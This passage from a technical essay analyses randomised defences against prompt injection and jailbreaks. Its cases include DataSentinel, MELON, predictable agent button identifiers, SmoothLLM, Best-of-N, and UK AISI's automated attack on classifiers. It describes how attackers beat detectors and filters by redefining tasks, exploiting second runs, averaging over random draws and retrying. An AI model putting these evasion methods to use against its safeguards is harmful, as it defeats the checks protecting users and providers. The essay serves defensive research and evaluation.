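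Nasr and colleagues bypassed DataSentinel in every case they tried, without trying to discover its hidden string. The main model's job was to judge either whether a text was positive or whether it was spam, and the attack had to make it do the other job. The attack text redefined the original job so that the new task looked like a way of carrying it out. The main model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as it would have with no defence. The string stayed secret, but its secrecy had no effect on whether the attack worked.

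### MELON's second run

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) hides a check in a second run of the agent. A hijacked agent acts on the attacker's text and no longer on the user's request, so the software runs the agent again on the same outside text but replaces the user's request with a neutral one, such as a request to summarise the content. If the agent tries to send the same email in both runs, the outside text probably prompted it, and the software blocks the email.

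The neutral prompt is less like a key than DataSentinel's string is, because it is an ordinary sentence and has been published, but a developer could easily replace it. When Zhu and colleagues tried four alternatives, such as requests to translate the text or check its grammar, attacks succeeded between 0.95% and 1.43% of the time, compared with 0.95% for the original.

The average success rate across four kinds of existing attack was 0.24% with GPT-4o and 1.27% with Llama 3.3. MELON roughly doubles the number of model calls, and it flagged 9.28% of ordinary tasks. Zhu and colleagues say that all of these false alarms occurred when users had asked the agent to carry out instructions it found elsewhere, a practice they consider a real risk.

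Nasr and colleagues' uninformed search succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3. Apparently by chance, it found texts that caused the harmful action in the real run but not in the neutral one. The search that was given the full design succeeded 95% of the time, and it soon found texts that had a different effect if the agent was only summarising.

Knowing the design helped an attacker mostly by revealing that a second run takes place. A developer could choose the neutral task at random for each request, so that an attacker couldn't prepare specifically for a summary. But only one of the two runs would include the user's request, and the search had usually exploited that difference without being given a description of it.

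Zhu and colleagues also propose using many neutral prompts at once and averaging the results, with a mathematical limit on the error. Suppose that the similarity between the real run and a neutral run averages 0.7 for attacks and 0.3 for harmless text, and that the software raises the alarm above 0.5. With 100 neutral prompts that err independently, the chance of missing an attack is at most

e^(−2 × 100 × 0.2²) = e^(−8) ≈ 0.03%.

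The guarantee protects against chance errors, but it assumes that an attacker can't change the 0.7 average. An attacker who finds a text that behaves well across neutral runs in general will bring that average below 0.5, and then adding prompts makes the system more likely to miss the attack.

MELON also checks only the agent's actions, so its hidden check doesn't cover attacks that work through what the agent writes to the user. Zhu and colleagues found that about 73% of the 66 existing attacks that got past MELON worked this way, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive.

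### Where a random value does work like a key

Choi and colleagues found a case in which a small secret stopped an attack. Some AI agents work from a list in which the software gives each button on a web page an identifier. The model chooses an identifier, and the software clicks the matching button. In three products, including Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, the identifiers were consecutive numbers, so an attacker who could post a review on a shop's page could predict them and make the agent click "Buy Now" instead of the button for more reviews. The attack failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which used random identifiers. The published example of one has eight hexadecimal digits, which allow about 4 billion values.

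The random identifiers worked because the attacker had to supply the right value himself and an ordinary program looked it up. A nearly correct identifier doesn't match any button, however persuasive the text around it may be. The four secrets compare with a cryptographic key as follows:

| | Fresh separator | DataSentinel's string | MELON's neutral prompt | Atlas's identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
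| Random | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cheap to replace | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Possible values | About 8 × 10^28 | About 8 billion | Five tested | About 4 billion |
| What checks it | The model | A program, but the model supplies the value | A program compares the two runs | A program |
| Ways to succeed without it | Persuade the model | Get the detector to repeat it, or redefine the task | Find text that acts only in the real run | Persuade the agent to click the real button |

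All four are easy to replace, and three are too random to guess in a few tries. But a secret that is hard to guess doesn't necessarily make the safeguard hard to break. The number of possible keys is a fair measure of a good cipher's strength, while the number of possible separators measures only how hard they are to guess, not how likely the model is to obey the text they enclose.

A cipher's user also keeps the key away from the enemy's messages, whereas PPA and DataSentinel put the secret in the same prompt as the attacker's text. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026) suggests that models are bad at keeping such secrets. It tested nine defence configurations against an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds, and every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. Gemini 2.5 Pro and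 GPT-5.4 revealed all the secrets in their prompts within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so later. The only defence that held was a filter in ordinary software that checked each reply before the user saw it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

Random separators are still worth using because they are very easy to add and prevent one easy kind of forgery. But a random value is more useful if a program checks it and an attacker can't get the model to supply it. Such checks cover only a narrow range of attacks. For example, a program can reject an identifier that doesn't exist, but if the agent clicks the real "Buy Now" button, the program can't check whether the user wanted to buy anything.

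## When random choice among safeguards helps

A system can also choose at random which safeguard checks a request. According to game theory, this can help the defender even if the attacker knows every safeguard and the odds that each will be chosen.

Suppose a guard can watch only one of two doors each night. If he always watches the front door, a burglar who notices can get in through the back every time. If the guard tosses a coin each evening, the burglar gets in half the time whichever door he tries, and knowing about the coin doesn't help him. Game theorists call such a plan a mixed strategy. The best odds depend on what is behind each door. With $90,000 behind the front door and $30,000 behind the back one, the guard should watch the front door three nights out of four. The burglar then steals $22,500 a night on average at either door, compared with $30,000 if the guard never left the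 front.

Security forces schedule some patrols at random. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) lists dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, fare inspections on the city's Metro and Coast Guard patrols in Boston harbour. An attacker can watch for weeks and learn how often a patrol passes, but not whether one will pass at the moment he chooses. Each random choice must stay hidden from him until he acts. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) shows that if he saw each choice first, the defender would do no better on average than with the best fixed arrangement.

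Flipping a coin to choose which door to watch helps the guard because he can't watch both, and because a burglar who picks the wrong one goes to prison and can't try again the next night. A chatbot's provider, by contrast, can usually run both of its filters on every request. A blocked prompt costs the attacker about a twentieth of a cent at UK AISI's prices, and the attacker can try again within seconds. Even if the provider closes a $20 account after every 100 blocked requests, each failure costs only about 20 cents.

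### Two filters with different weaknesses

Suppose a provider has two filters, A and B, which each block 0.05% of harmless requests, and an attacker has a prompt that beats A but not B. If the provider uses only A, the prompt works every time. If the provider picks a filter at random for each request, the prompt works half the time. But the attacker can send it again, and the chance that it gets through at least once in five tries is

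1 − 0.5^5 ≈ 97%.

If the provider runs both filters and blocks the request whenever either one flags it, the prompt never works. This takes about twice the computing. It also doubles the false positive rate, to 0.1%, if the filters wrongly block different harmless requests rather than the same ones. The provider could loosen both thresholds until the pair together blocks only 0.05% of harmless requests, but each filter would then miss some attacks it used to catch.

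Choosing between filters at random doesn't make an attacker's first success harder to find than using one filter alone. In the earlier example, where one disguise in a hundred beats each filter, he needs about 100 tries either way, compared with about 10,000 against both filters together. Random choice only makes a disguise less reliable once he has found it. A disguise that beats one filter gets through half the time, so he needs about 16 requests instead of eight to get answers to eight questions. That unreliability would be a serious obstacle only if he couldn't repeat a failed request, since the chance of getting through eight times in a row is 1 in 256.

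Prompt injection comes closer to that situation. An attacker who has bought filter A and practised on it may get only one chance to hijack a company's AI assistant by email. If his attack beats A but not B, and the company picks between them with equal probability, he succeeds half the time instead of every time. But if he emails a hundred such companies, he can expect to hijack about fifty of their assistants.

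### Choosing once per account

A provider can make retries harder by randomly choosing a filter for each account and keeping it. The attacker's prompt then works either every time or never on a given account, so trying it five times there is no better than trying it once. To retry, he now needs a new account instead of just another query. With five accounts, he again has a 97% chance that the prompt works on at least one.

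The disadvantage of keeping each account on one filter is that an attacker can study that filter for as long as the account lasts. He can also use several accounts to find out where the provider's checks are weakest. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) describes a similar problem in airport security, and argues that the American system of profiling passengers was less secure than random searches. If officials search people with the same profiles every time, a terrorist group can send its members on harmless flights and then choose those who weren't searched for the attack.

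A compromise is to make a new draw for each account every day. *Accountable Algorithms* (2012), a post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, describes how airport officials could fairly choose which passengers to search in this way. Each day they would commit to a secret number, roll dice in public and add the number to the roll to make a key. They would then use a published formula to combine the key with each passenger's name and determine whether to search him. Passengers couldn't predict the result or change it by rejoining the queue. At the end of the day the officials would reveal the secret number, and anyone could check that they had followed the procedure.

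A provider could apply such a formula to the account's identifier or to the text of the prompt. If the provider used the text, sending the same prompt again would always lead to the same filter, but an attacker could get a new draw by changing a word.

The following table compares the options for a prompt that beats filter A. The fourth column assumes that 40% of the prompts that beat A also beat B.

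| Option | Passes in one try | Passes at least once in five tries | Same, with 40% shared weaknesses | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.05% |
| Random choice per request | 50% | 97% | 98% | 0.05% |
| Random choice per account, one account | 50% | 50% | 70% | 0.05% |
| Both filters, block if either objects | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0.05% to 0.1% |

Shared weaknesses make every option that uses filter B less useful. If every prompt that gets past A also gets past B, all the options give the same result and the second filter is a waste of money. Developers run this risk because they tend to train their filters on similar data for the same purpose.

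Making filters different on purpose can also make them less accurate on ordinary inputs. *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics* (2012) compared a spam filter that used all the available features of an email with a random choice between two filters trained on different features. The random choice held up much better under attack, but it made more than twice as many mistakes on ordinary email, with an accuracy of 96.2% compared with 98.4% for the single filter.

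### Noisy feedback

Randomness can also hinder an attacker who is still searching for a prompt. Automated attacks such as UK AISI's improve a prompt by trying slightly different versions of it. One query shows whether a version gets past a fixed filter, but when the filter is chosen at random, a good version may fail and a worse one may pass.

With only two filters, this is a small nuisance. A prompt gets through never, half the time or always, and the attacker can distinguish these cases in a handful of queries. The noise matters more when there are many possible outcomes. Suppose that the provider draws from 20 filters. One version of a prompt beats ten of them and so passes 50% of the time, while a slightly better version beats eleven and passes 55% of the time. If the attacker sends each version n times, the standard error of the difference between the two pass rates he observes is

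√(0.5 × 0.5/n + 0.55 × 0.45/n) ≈ √(0.5/n).

The five-point difference equals two standard errors when n is about 800, and he will then pick the better version about 98% of the time. In general, detecting a difference of d this reliably takes about 2/d² queries per version, which is 200 for ten percentage points and 20,000 for one.

At a twentieth of a cent each, 800 queries cost 40 cents, but a long search needs many such comparisons. If UK AISI's researchers had needed to repeat every query in their search against Anthropic's classifiers 800 times, the search would have cost $264,000 instead of $330. This estimate is probably far too high, because an attacker can drop a hopeless version after a few tries and save the long comparisons for close cases. But the noise can't stop an attacker altogether, because it averages out over enough queries.

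Noise is more useful when the provider also closes accounts. An attacker comparing the 50% and 55% versions of a prompt would have about 760 requests blocked. If the provider closes an account after 100 blocked requests, the attacker would lose seven accounts while testing one small improvement.

Anthropic's preliminary findings suggest that choosing at random between two similar classifiers could slow UK AISI's attack. The reason may be that the attack concentrates on borderline prompts. Similar classifiers disagree only about these prompts, so this is where the random choice would make verdicts least reliable. It does little against a prompt that clearly gets past both classifiers.

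*Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020) gives a formal guarantee of this kind. For a task with two clearly separated categories, a developer can add randomness to a classifier so that an attacker needs a number of queries at least proportional to

ε / (√d × ε′),

where ε is the gap between the categories, ε′ is the largest change the attacker can make to an input and d is the number of dimensions the input has. The randomness at most doubles the classifier's error rate. The guarantee is useful when the attacker can make only tiny changes, as with an image that must still look the same. Someone writing a jailbreak can reword the whole prompt, which makes ε′ so large that the formula guarantees almost nothing.

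### Copying a randomised filter

An attacker may prefer to build a copy of the filter and test attacks on it. *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) shows that a copy is easy to build in theory when the defender uses one fixed filter. If the defender has a method that can learn to tell good inputs from bad ones, the attacker can use the same method to learn the filter from its decisions.

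With a random choice between two filters, some error remains however many verdicts the attacker collects. If the defender uses one filter with probability p and the other the rest of the time, the best copy gets a share

Δ × min(p, 1 − p)

of the verdicts wrong, where Δ is the share of inputs on which the filters disagree. An even split between filters that disagree on 5% of inputs leaves the attacker with an error of 2.5%. But two very accurate filters can't disagree often, because at least one of them is wrong whenever they do. When Vorobeychik and Li tried this with spam filters, the benefit of randomness faded as they gave the defender more training data.

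They also asked what odds the defender should choose, and found that the best choice is nearly always either an even split or the better filter alone. This differs from the door example, where the more valuable door got a larger share. As the defender uses the worse filter more often, the attacker's copying error and the defender's own mistakes both rise linearly until the split is even, so if a little mixing is worthwhile, more is better up to that point.

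For example, suppose the filters make mistakes on 4% and 2% of inputs and disagree on 5%. A defender who cares equally about accuracy and about making the filters hard to copy should split evenly between them, because the 5% disagreement rate is larger than the 2-point gap in error rates. A defender who cares three times as much about accuracy should use only the better filter, because tripling the gap gives 6 points, which is more than 5. In Vorobeychik and Li's model of the attacks themselves, the defender should always split evenly against highly targeted attacks and usually rely on the better filter against indiscriminate ones.

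### When a mixture beats every single classifier

Most of the mathematical work on random choice concerns image classifiers. It usually assumes that the attacker knows everything except the outcome of the random choice and makes one small change to each image. *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proves that under these conditions no single classifier is best against every attack, provided that the attacker incurs a small penalty for attacking. Retraining a classifier to resist the best attack on it moves its weak spots, and the attacker can then target the new ones.

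Pinot and colleagues also prove that a developer can always improve on a single classifier by training a second one against the best attack on the first, then using the first most of the time and the second otherwise. In their simplest example, the attacker can make an ordinary classifier misclassify eight points, or seven after retraining. With an even random choice between two classifiers, the average falls to 6.5 points. The random choice gives the attacker new points to target, but many attacks work only half the time.

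The proof assumes that the attacker doesn't randomise. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) drops this assumption and shows that the game has an approximate equilibrium when both sides randomise, so neither can gain much by changing how it randomises. Neither result shows how large the improvement will be in practice. Pinot and colleagues measured a substantial improvement, but *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) found that the mixture was less robust than a single classifier under a better attack.

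Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, then worked out exactly when mixing two classifiers helps. Let a and b be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can beat classifiers A and B. Let s be the share on which he can beat either one, but not both with the same change. Against an even random choice, his success rate is

(a + b − s)/2.

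Random choice lowers the attacker's success rate below what it would be against the better classifier alone only if s is greater than the difference between a and b. It therefore helps only when the classifiers are about equally strong and have mostly separate weaknesses. Otherwise, the best policy is to use the stronger one every time.

Suppose an attacker who prepares for the right safeguard succeeds 30% of the time against safeguard A and 34% of the time against safeguard B, and that preparing for the wrong one lowers the success rate against either by 20 percentage points. If the developer chooses between A and B at random with equal probability, the attacker's success rate falls to 22%. If preparing for the wrong safeguard lowered the rate by only 2 points, random choice would give the attacker a 31% success rate, and the developer should use A alone, which keeps it at 30%.

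The formula assumes the attacker gets one try per input. If he can retry as often as he likes, he will eventually get through on any input where either classifier has a weakness. We can extend the example to cover retries, but the results depend on how many inputs have a single change that beats both classifiers, which could be anything from 0% to 10%.

| Rule | Attacker's success rate |
|---|---|
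| A alone | 30% |
| B alone | 34% |
| Random choice, one try | 22% |
| Random choice, unlimited tries | 34% to 44% |
| Block if either objects | 0% to 10% |

A random choice between two filters is better than either one if the attacker gets one try, but with unlimited tries it is no better than the weaker filter and may be worse than both. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem and advises designers to avoid randomness where possible when attackers know the design.

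In theory, random choice could help more when there are more classifiers to choose from. Dbouk and Shanbhag show that if the classifiers are ordered from strongest to weakest, the attacker's success rate can't fall below the smallest value of η_k/k, where η_k is the success rate against the k-th classifier alone. Four classifiers that each fail 51% of the time could at best bring the rate down to about 13%. When they trained four classifiers for a standard image test, random choice lowered the rate only from 51% to 48%, because most attacks that beat one classifier also beat the others.

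Running all four classifiers on every image and combining their scores gave almost exactly the same small gain as choosing one at random, but took four times as much computation. A developer with only enough computing power to run one large filter per request might have a similar reason to choose at random.

### Why a fixed rule can do as well

*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) extends the condition for two classifiers to any number. It shows that the attacker's success rate against a mixture is his average success rate against its members minus the "matching penny gap", which measures how often he could beat several of the classifiers separately but not all with the same change. The name comes from a children's game in which one player wins if two pennies match and the other wins if they don't, so a predictable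 player can be beaten.

They also prove that for any random choice in a yes-or-no task, some fixed rule does at least as well. The rule blocks an input whenever the random system's probability of blocking it is above a set level. With two equally likely filters, there are only two such rules: block if either filter objects, or block only if both do. The random choice performs exactly halfway between them, so at least one of them must be as good as the random choice. In the example above, the success rate is 0% to 10% when either objection is enough to block and 34% to 44% when both are required, and the midpoint is always 22%.

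Randomness may still help a filter that either allows or blocks a request, even though the theorem seems to rule this out for yes-or-no tasks. The theorem measures only how often an attacker succeeds when he already knows everything except the draw. It leaves out the benefit of noisy feedback against attackers who are still learning how the filter behaves, and the cost of running every filter on every request. Its single score also combines misses and false positives, while a provider may have a firm limit on false positives that the stricter rule would break.

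The result also doesn't extend to tasks with more than two categories. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (2025) finds that randomness can significantly reduce the best achievable error in those tasks. That might matter to a provider whose system chooses between answering fully, answering cautiously and refusing.

Filters that add random noise to their inputs have too many possible noise patterns for a provider to try them all. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proposes drawing a fixed set of patterns in advance and taking the majority verdict over that set every time. The same input then always gets the same verdict, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating it.

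### Random thresholds

A provider could also keep one filter and vary its threshold at random. The theorems for image classifiers imply that this shouldn't help. A prompt that gets past a strict threshold also gets past a lenient one, so the settings have no separate weaknesses and the matching penny gap is zero.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) nevertheless concludes that a defender must choose at random among a small set of thresholds. Its conclusion probably differs because some attacks in its model are worth more to the attacker than others. If the threshold is fixed, the attacker can choose the most profitable attack that falls just short of it, but if it is random, he has to choose a less profitable attack or risk detection.

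This describes some misuse of language models better than the all-or-nothing model does. A detailed answer about a weapon is more useful to an attacker than a vague one, but a filter is also more likely to catch it. The random threshold still gives little protection against someone who can keep asking for the detailed answer until the threshold happens to be lenient.

### When retries work against the attacker

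Retries help an attacker because a filter usually does no more than block the request. They can hurt him if each attempt carries a risk of losing something valuable. Suppose that a provider has people read a random 1% of conversations and that a reader always recognises an attack. One hostile conversation has a 99% chance of escaping notice, but for 300 of them the chance that the readers see at least one is

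1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

A model can check every request, but no provider could afford to have people read millions of conversations a day. If reviewers read only what a filter flags, an attacker who learns to avoid being flagged also avoids the reviewers. If they also read a small random sample of conversations, he can't be sure of escaping review, even if he knows the sample's size.

How much this deters him depends on what happens after the readers notice an attack. If the provider only closes an account that cost $1, he can carry on with another. If it can ban him personally or report him to the police, he is in much the same position as the burglar. The review may also come too late to stop him from getting the answer he wanted.

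## Tests of randomised safeguards

Researchers have tested randomised defences far more thoroughly on image classifiers than on language models. Several of these defences did well in their designers' tests but failed almost completely against better attacks.

### Changing images at random

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) proposed enlarging each image by a random amount of up to about 10% and placing it at a random position inside a border before classifying it. This gives about 12,500 combinations of size and position. The paper claimed that the method made classifiers much more robust and hardly affected their accuracy on ordinary images. An entry that combined the method with other training came second in a 2017 competition, as Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner note in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022).

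An attacker who has a copy of an image classifier usually follows its gradient. He calculates how each pixel affects the answer, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that makes a mistake more likely, and repeats this up to thousands of times. If the classifier randomly resizes and moves the image each time, the best direction for one version of the image may be wrong for the next.

### Attacking the average

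Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, got around this by attacking the average over all the draws. They knew everything about each defence except how the dice would fall. If the defence applies a random transformation t, drawn from a known distribution T, the attacker tries to raise

E_{t∼T}[f(t(x))],

where x is the image, f is the classifier's score for the label he wants, and E is the average over the draws. The direction in which to change the pixels is

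∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/m) × [∇f(t₁(x)) + … + ∇f(tₘ(x))],

so he calculates the direction for m random draws and takes the mean.

Averaging over the defence's random draws removes most of the protection, because the average isn't random. The attacker no longer has to predict the next draw and can instead look for an image that fools the classifier under nearly all of them.

The number of possible draws matters surprisingly little, because an attacker doesn't have to see them all if they share weaknesses. Similarly, a poll of 1,000 voters is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) acknowledges that step-by-step attacks had beaten its defence by seeing every random arrangement of the parts, but suggests that a network of 25 or more layers would have too many arrangements for this. However,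 *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that exponentially more possibilities may not make attacks exponentially harder.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. They defeated six completely and one partially. Three of the six relied on randomness:

| Defence | What it randomised | Problem with the designers' own test | Accuracy under the new attack |
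|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing and padding | Size and position of the image | Covered only a few fixed patterns | 0% |
| Activation pruning | Which parts of the network to switch off | Took one step instead of many | 0% |
| Input transformations | Among other things, which pixels or patches to replace | Found no attack that worked with full knowledge of the defence | 0% |

In their designers' tests, the resizing defence kept 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack, and the best of the input transformations kept over 60%. The designers of the resizing defence considered an attack on many more random draws at once but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues' altered images later fooled the resizing defence ten times out of ten.

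The designers of the input transformations said that one of them might be stronger if the attacker didn't know exactly how it worked. If so, some of its robustness would come from keeping its design secret.

A classifier without any randomness did much better than the random ones. Its designers used adversarial training, which means training a classifier on attacked images until it labels them correctly. It kept 47% accuracy, while activation pruning fell to 0% on the same set of images and under the same limit on changes.

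Averaging defeats a randomised defence only if some input succeeds under most of the random draws. If a guard tosses a coin to choose which of two doors to watch, averaging can't help a burglar get in more than half the time. The image defences failed because their random variants shared nearly all their weaknesses.

### Adding more randomness

Designers responded by adding more randomness. Barrage of Random Transforms, or BaRT (2019), put each image through a random sequence of changes, such as blurring, cropping and compression, each with a random strength. Its designers reported that it made models 24 times as accurate under attack as earlier defences did.

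Sitawarin and colleagues built their own version of BaRT, because its designers couldn't release the code, and tested it on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten categories. An attack like the one in the original tests, which used a rough approximation of each transformation, left it with 52% accuracy. When they calculated the transformations' effects exactly wherever possible, accuracy fell to 25%. A good part of BaRT's apparent strength therefore came from the attack's poor approximations.

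The researchers then tuned a random defence of this type to make it as strong as they could, and attacked it again. CIFAR-10 is a set of much smaller images.

| | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random defence, no attack | 89% | 81% |
| Random defence, standard averaging attack | 71% | 34% |
| Random defence, improved averaging attack | 6% | 30% |
| Two non-random classifiers with adversarial training, under attack | 33% and 37% | 45% and 47% |

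On Imagenette, the random defence was far worse than the non-random ones, but a tester who used only the standard attack would have concluded that it was about twice as good. The standard attack failed because the best direction varied so much between random draws that averaging a few draws gave an unreliable estimate. The improved attack reduced this variation by averaging the classifier's scores before calculating the direction and by carrying over momentum from earlier steps.

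Randomness slowed the attack. The improved attack needed more than 1,000 steps before it stopped making progress, while about ten steps come close to the best result against an ordinary classifier. In the tests that used ten random draws per step, the attack therefore took about 1,000 times as much computation as an attack on an ordinary classifier.

Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence isn't more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. That seems right when attackers can run a copy of the system on their own computers. It is less convincing when they have to send every query to a provider that may close their accounts, because they could run out of accounts long before they collect enough responses to average out the randomness.

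### Accuracy and unpredictability

Attackers often did not need to average over a defence's random draws. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) attacked five random defences that earlier researchers had broken by averaging, this time using a single draw per step. These simpler attacks succeeded between 96% and 100% of the time. The attack on the resizing defence took 200 gradient calculations, compared with 30,000 for the attack that averaged 30 draws at each of its 1,000 steps. An attack with many small steps uses many different draws, so the errors tend to cancel out.

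Gao and colleagues also describe a deeper problem. A classifier must stay accurate on ordinary images, so designers train it to give the same answer whatever the random change. The better this training works, the less the randomness affects the classifier's answers, including its answers to attacks.

They prove this for a very simple classifier. Each input is a single number x, which varies around −1 for one class and +1 for the other with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier goes by the sign of x, and an attacker can shift x by up to ε. The share of correct answers that survive the attack is

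Φ(1 − ε)/Φ(1),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. The defence adds a random number that averages 1. The designer can then retrain the classifier to allow for this shift, and can also take a majority vote over many draws.

The table works this out for an attacker with ε = 0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 1.

| Classifier | Correct, no attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
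|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84% | 69% | 82% |
| Noise, no retraining | 71% | 61% | 86% |
| Noise, with retraining | 76% | 64% | 84% |
| Noise, retraining and majority vote | 84% | 69% | 82% |

In this example, the noisy classifiers get fewer inputs right under attack than the plain one. Noise helps a little by the measure in the last column, which Gao and colleagues use, but that measure ignores the answers that the noise itself makes wrong. Noise would raise the number of correct answers only against an attacker strong enough to beat the plain classifier more than half the time (ε above 1). The majority vote restores the lost accuracy but also removes any benefit from the noise.

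In conference slides on this work, Gao calls such defences "not promising", although they make black-box attacks harder. Gao suggests looking for randomness that forces an attacker to solve separate problems whose solutions don't transfer, for example by using models as different from each other as possible.

Randomised defences have done better against attackers who didn't know about them. In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2020) tested a defence that adds noise to every pixel and then smooths the image. Against attackers who had the classifier but didn't know about the defence, accuracy was about 53% in one ImageNet test and 70% in another. Fully informed attackers defeated this defence and two other randomised ones, though more randomness forced them to take more steps or make larger changes to the images.

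The unaware attackers were at a disadvantage because they had prepared their images for a classifier with no defence. An attacker who can query the real system would soon notice that the images weren't working and try something else. The experiment therefore shows how well randomness works while attackers don't expect it, and the results probably don't hold for long after they discover it.

### Scrambling prompts and voting

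SmoothLLM (2023) applied this approach to language models. It randomly alters characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the model's behaviour on the majority of them. It targets attacks that add a string of odd-looking characters to a request. An automated search finds these strings by making many precise adjustments, so a few random changes may ruin them. Such changes are less likely to stop a jailbreak that relies on a persuasive story, because the story is still readable with typing errors in it.

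*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) compares SmoothLLM with other defences against eight sets of jailbreaks on Llama 2, an old model from Meta. SmoothLLM's scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.84 across the eight sets (higher is better), with 0.55 on the best-known odd-characters attack. The paper's own defence scored between 0.92 and 0.96. The results suggest that SmoothLLM's protection is very uneven, but they come from the designers of a rival method, and the test used general-purpose jailbreaks rather than attacks designed to get around SmoothLLM's random changes.

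Voting also makes SmoothLLM much less random than it sounds. If the system makes 11 copies of a prompt and each has a 30% chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance that most of them get one is only about 8%. If each copy has a 70% chance, it is about 92%.

Judging a prompt by many randomly altered copies helps the developer in one way, because an attacker with a weak prompt gains less by sending it again. But the system then behaves almost like a fixed rule that blocks any prompt whose altered copies mostly fail. An attacker who knows the published method can run it on their own model, count how many altered copies succeed, and improve the prompt until most of them do. This attacks the average result, as Athalye and colleagues did with images, but it doesn't need a gradient.

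### Choosing among language models

Some researchers have proposed choosing at random among several language models, or varying a model's settings, so that an attacker can't be sure which model or settings are in use. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists this as a moving-target defence, though it is a randomised safeguard if the system chooses again for each request.

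Picking a model at random protects less when the models share more jailbreaks. In the same survey, WordGame, an attack that replaces the harmful words in a request with word puzzles, succeeded more than 92% of the time on each of Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A system that picked one of the three at random would therefore have failed against it more than 92% of the time. These models are old, and newer ones may have less in common, but developers still train their models in broadly similar ways.

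If a service chooses at random among models that differ a lot in robustness, the weak ones undermine the protection the strong ones provide. For example, a service that chose between Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5, which performed very differently in FAR.AI's tests, would be easy to attack whenever it picked Grok.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking

Attackers can also use randomness. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Peng and colleagues mention PromptInject, an early attack tool that exploited this randomness and required little skill to use.

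Best-of-N jailbreaking, which Hughes, Price and colleagues introduced in 2024, also relies on chance. The attacker sends many random variations of a request and keeps whichever one works, without needing to learn from the failures. One success is enough, so if he sends a thousand variations, the safeguard has to block every one.

A randomised safeguard can give such an attacker chances he wouldn't otherwise have. Suppose a fixed filter scores a certain prompt slightly above its threshold and so blocks it every time. If the developer adds noise that lets the prompt through 1% of the time, the attacker can expect to succeed after about 100 tries. When Sharad and colleagues added noise to their image classifier, many altered images that had either always or never fooled it also began to fool it some of the time.

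The way errors are counted can greatly affect how robust a random defence appears. In tests by Sitawarin and colleagues, a standard set of attacks lowered their random defence's average accuracy on Imagenette by less than 4 percentage points. When they counted an image as misclassified if the classifier got it wrong even once during the attack, accuracy fell by nearly 12 points. They thought this stricter count might be more realistic in some settings, but left it out of their main results because the best attack under it would be very different.

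Repeated random attempts do not defeat every safeguard, however. A version of Best-of-N that put random text in front of a harmful question never got past Davies and colleagues' simple test filter. When each attempt has almost no chance of success, an attacker has to learn from the failed ones.

### Two similar classifiers

The result closest to current practice is also the least detailed. Davies and colleagues devote one sentence of their paper's appendix to Anthropic's preliminary finding that choosing randomly between two similarly trained classifiers may help against UK AISI's attack, even though each is vulnerable alone. The appendix gives no figures for how often the attack succeeded against the pair or how many more queries it needed. Davies and colleagues designed the attack for a classifier that always gives the same verdict on the same input, and say they didn't consider highly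 random classifiers.

The attack's design suggests why a second classifier might confuse it. The attack keeps a group of candidate prompts and tries them on partly scrambled versions of a harmful question. It looks for versions that only some candidates get past the classifier, since these show which candidates are better.

Now suppose that all ten candidates get a certain version past classifier A, and none gets it past classifier B. This version is useless for comparing them. But if the provider picks a classifier at random each time, the results will be mixed with probability

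1 − 2 × 0.5^10 ≈ 99.8%.

The attack would almost certainly keep the useless version and then select candidates by luck.

An attacker who knew about the second classifier could adapt by counting a candidate prompt as successful only if it got through five times in a row. A candidate that beats only one of the classifiers would do this one time in 32. The search would take longer, but less than five times as long, because he could drop a candidate as soon as the system blocked it. He would also have to find a prompt that beats both classifiers, but this wouldn't be much harder than beating one if they share most of their weaknesses, as similarly trained classifiers may well do.

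Anthropic's finding could therefore mean that random choice is an easy way to make an attacker's search take much more work, or only that it defeats the first version of an attack that somebody could fix in a few hours.

### What a good test would include

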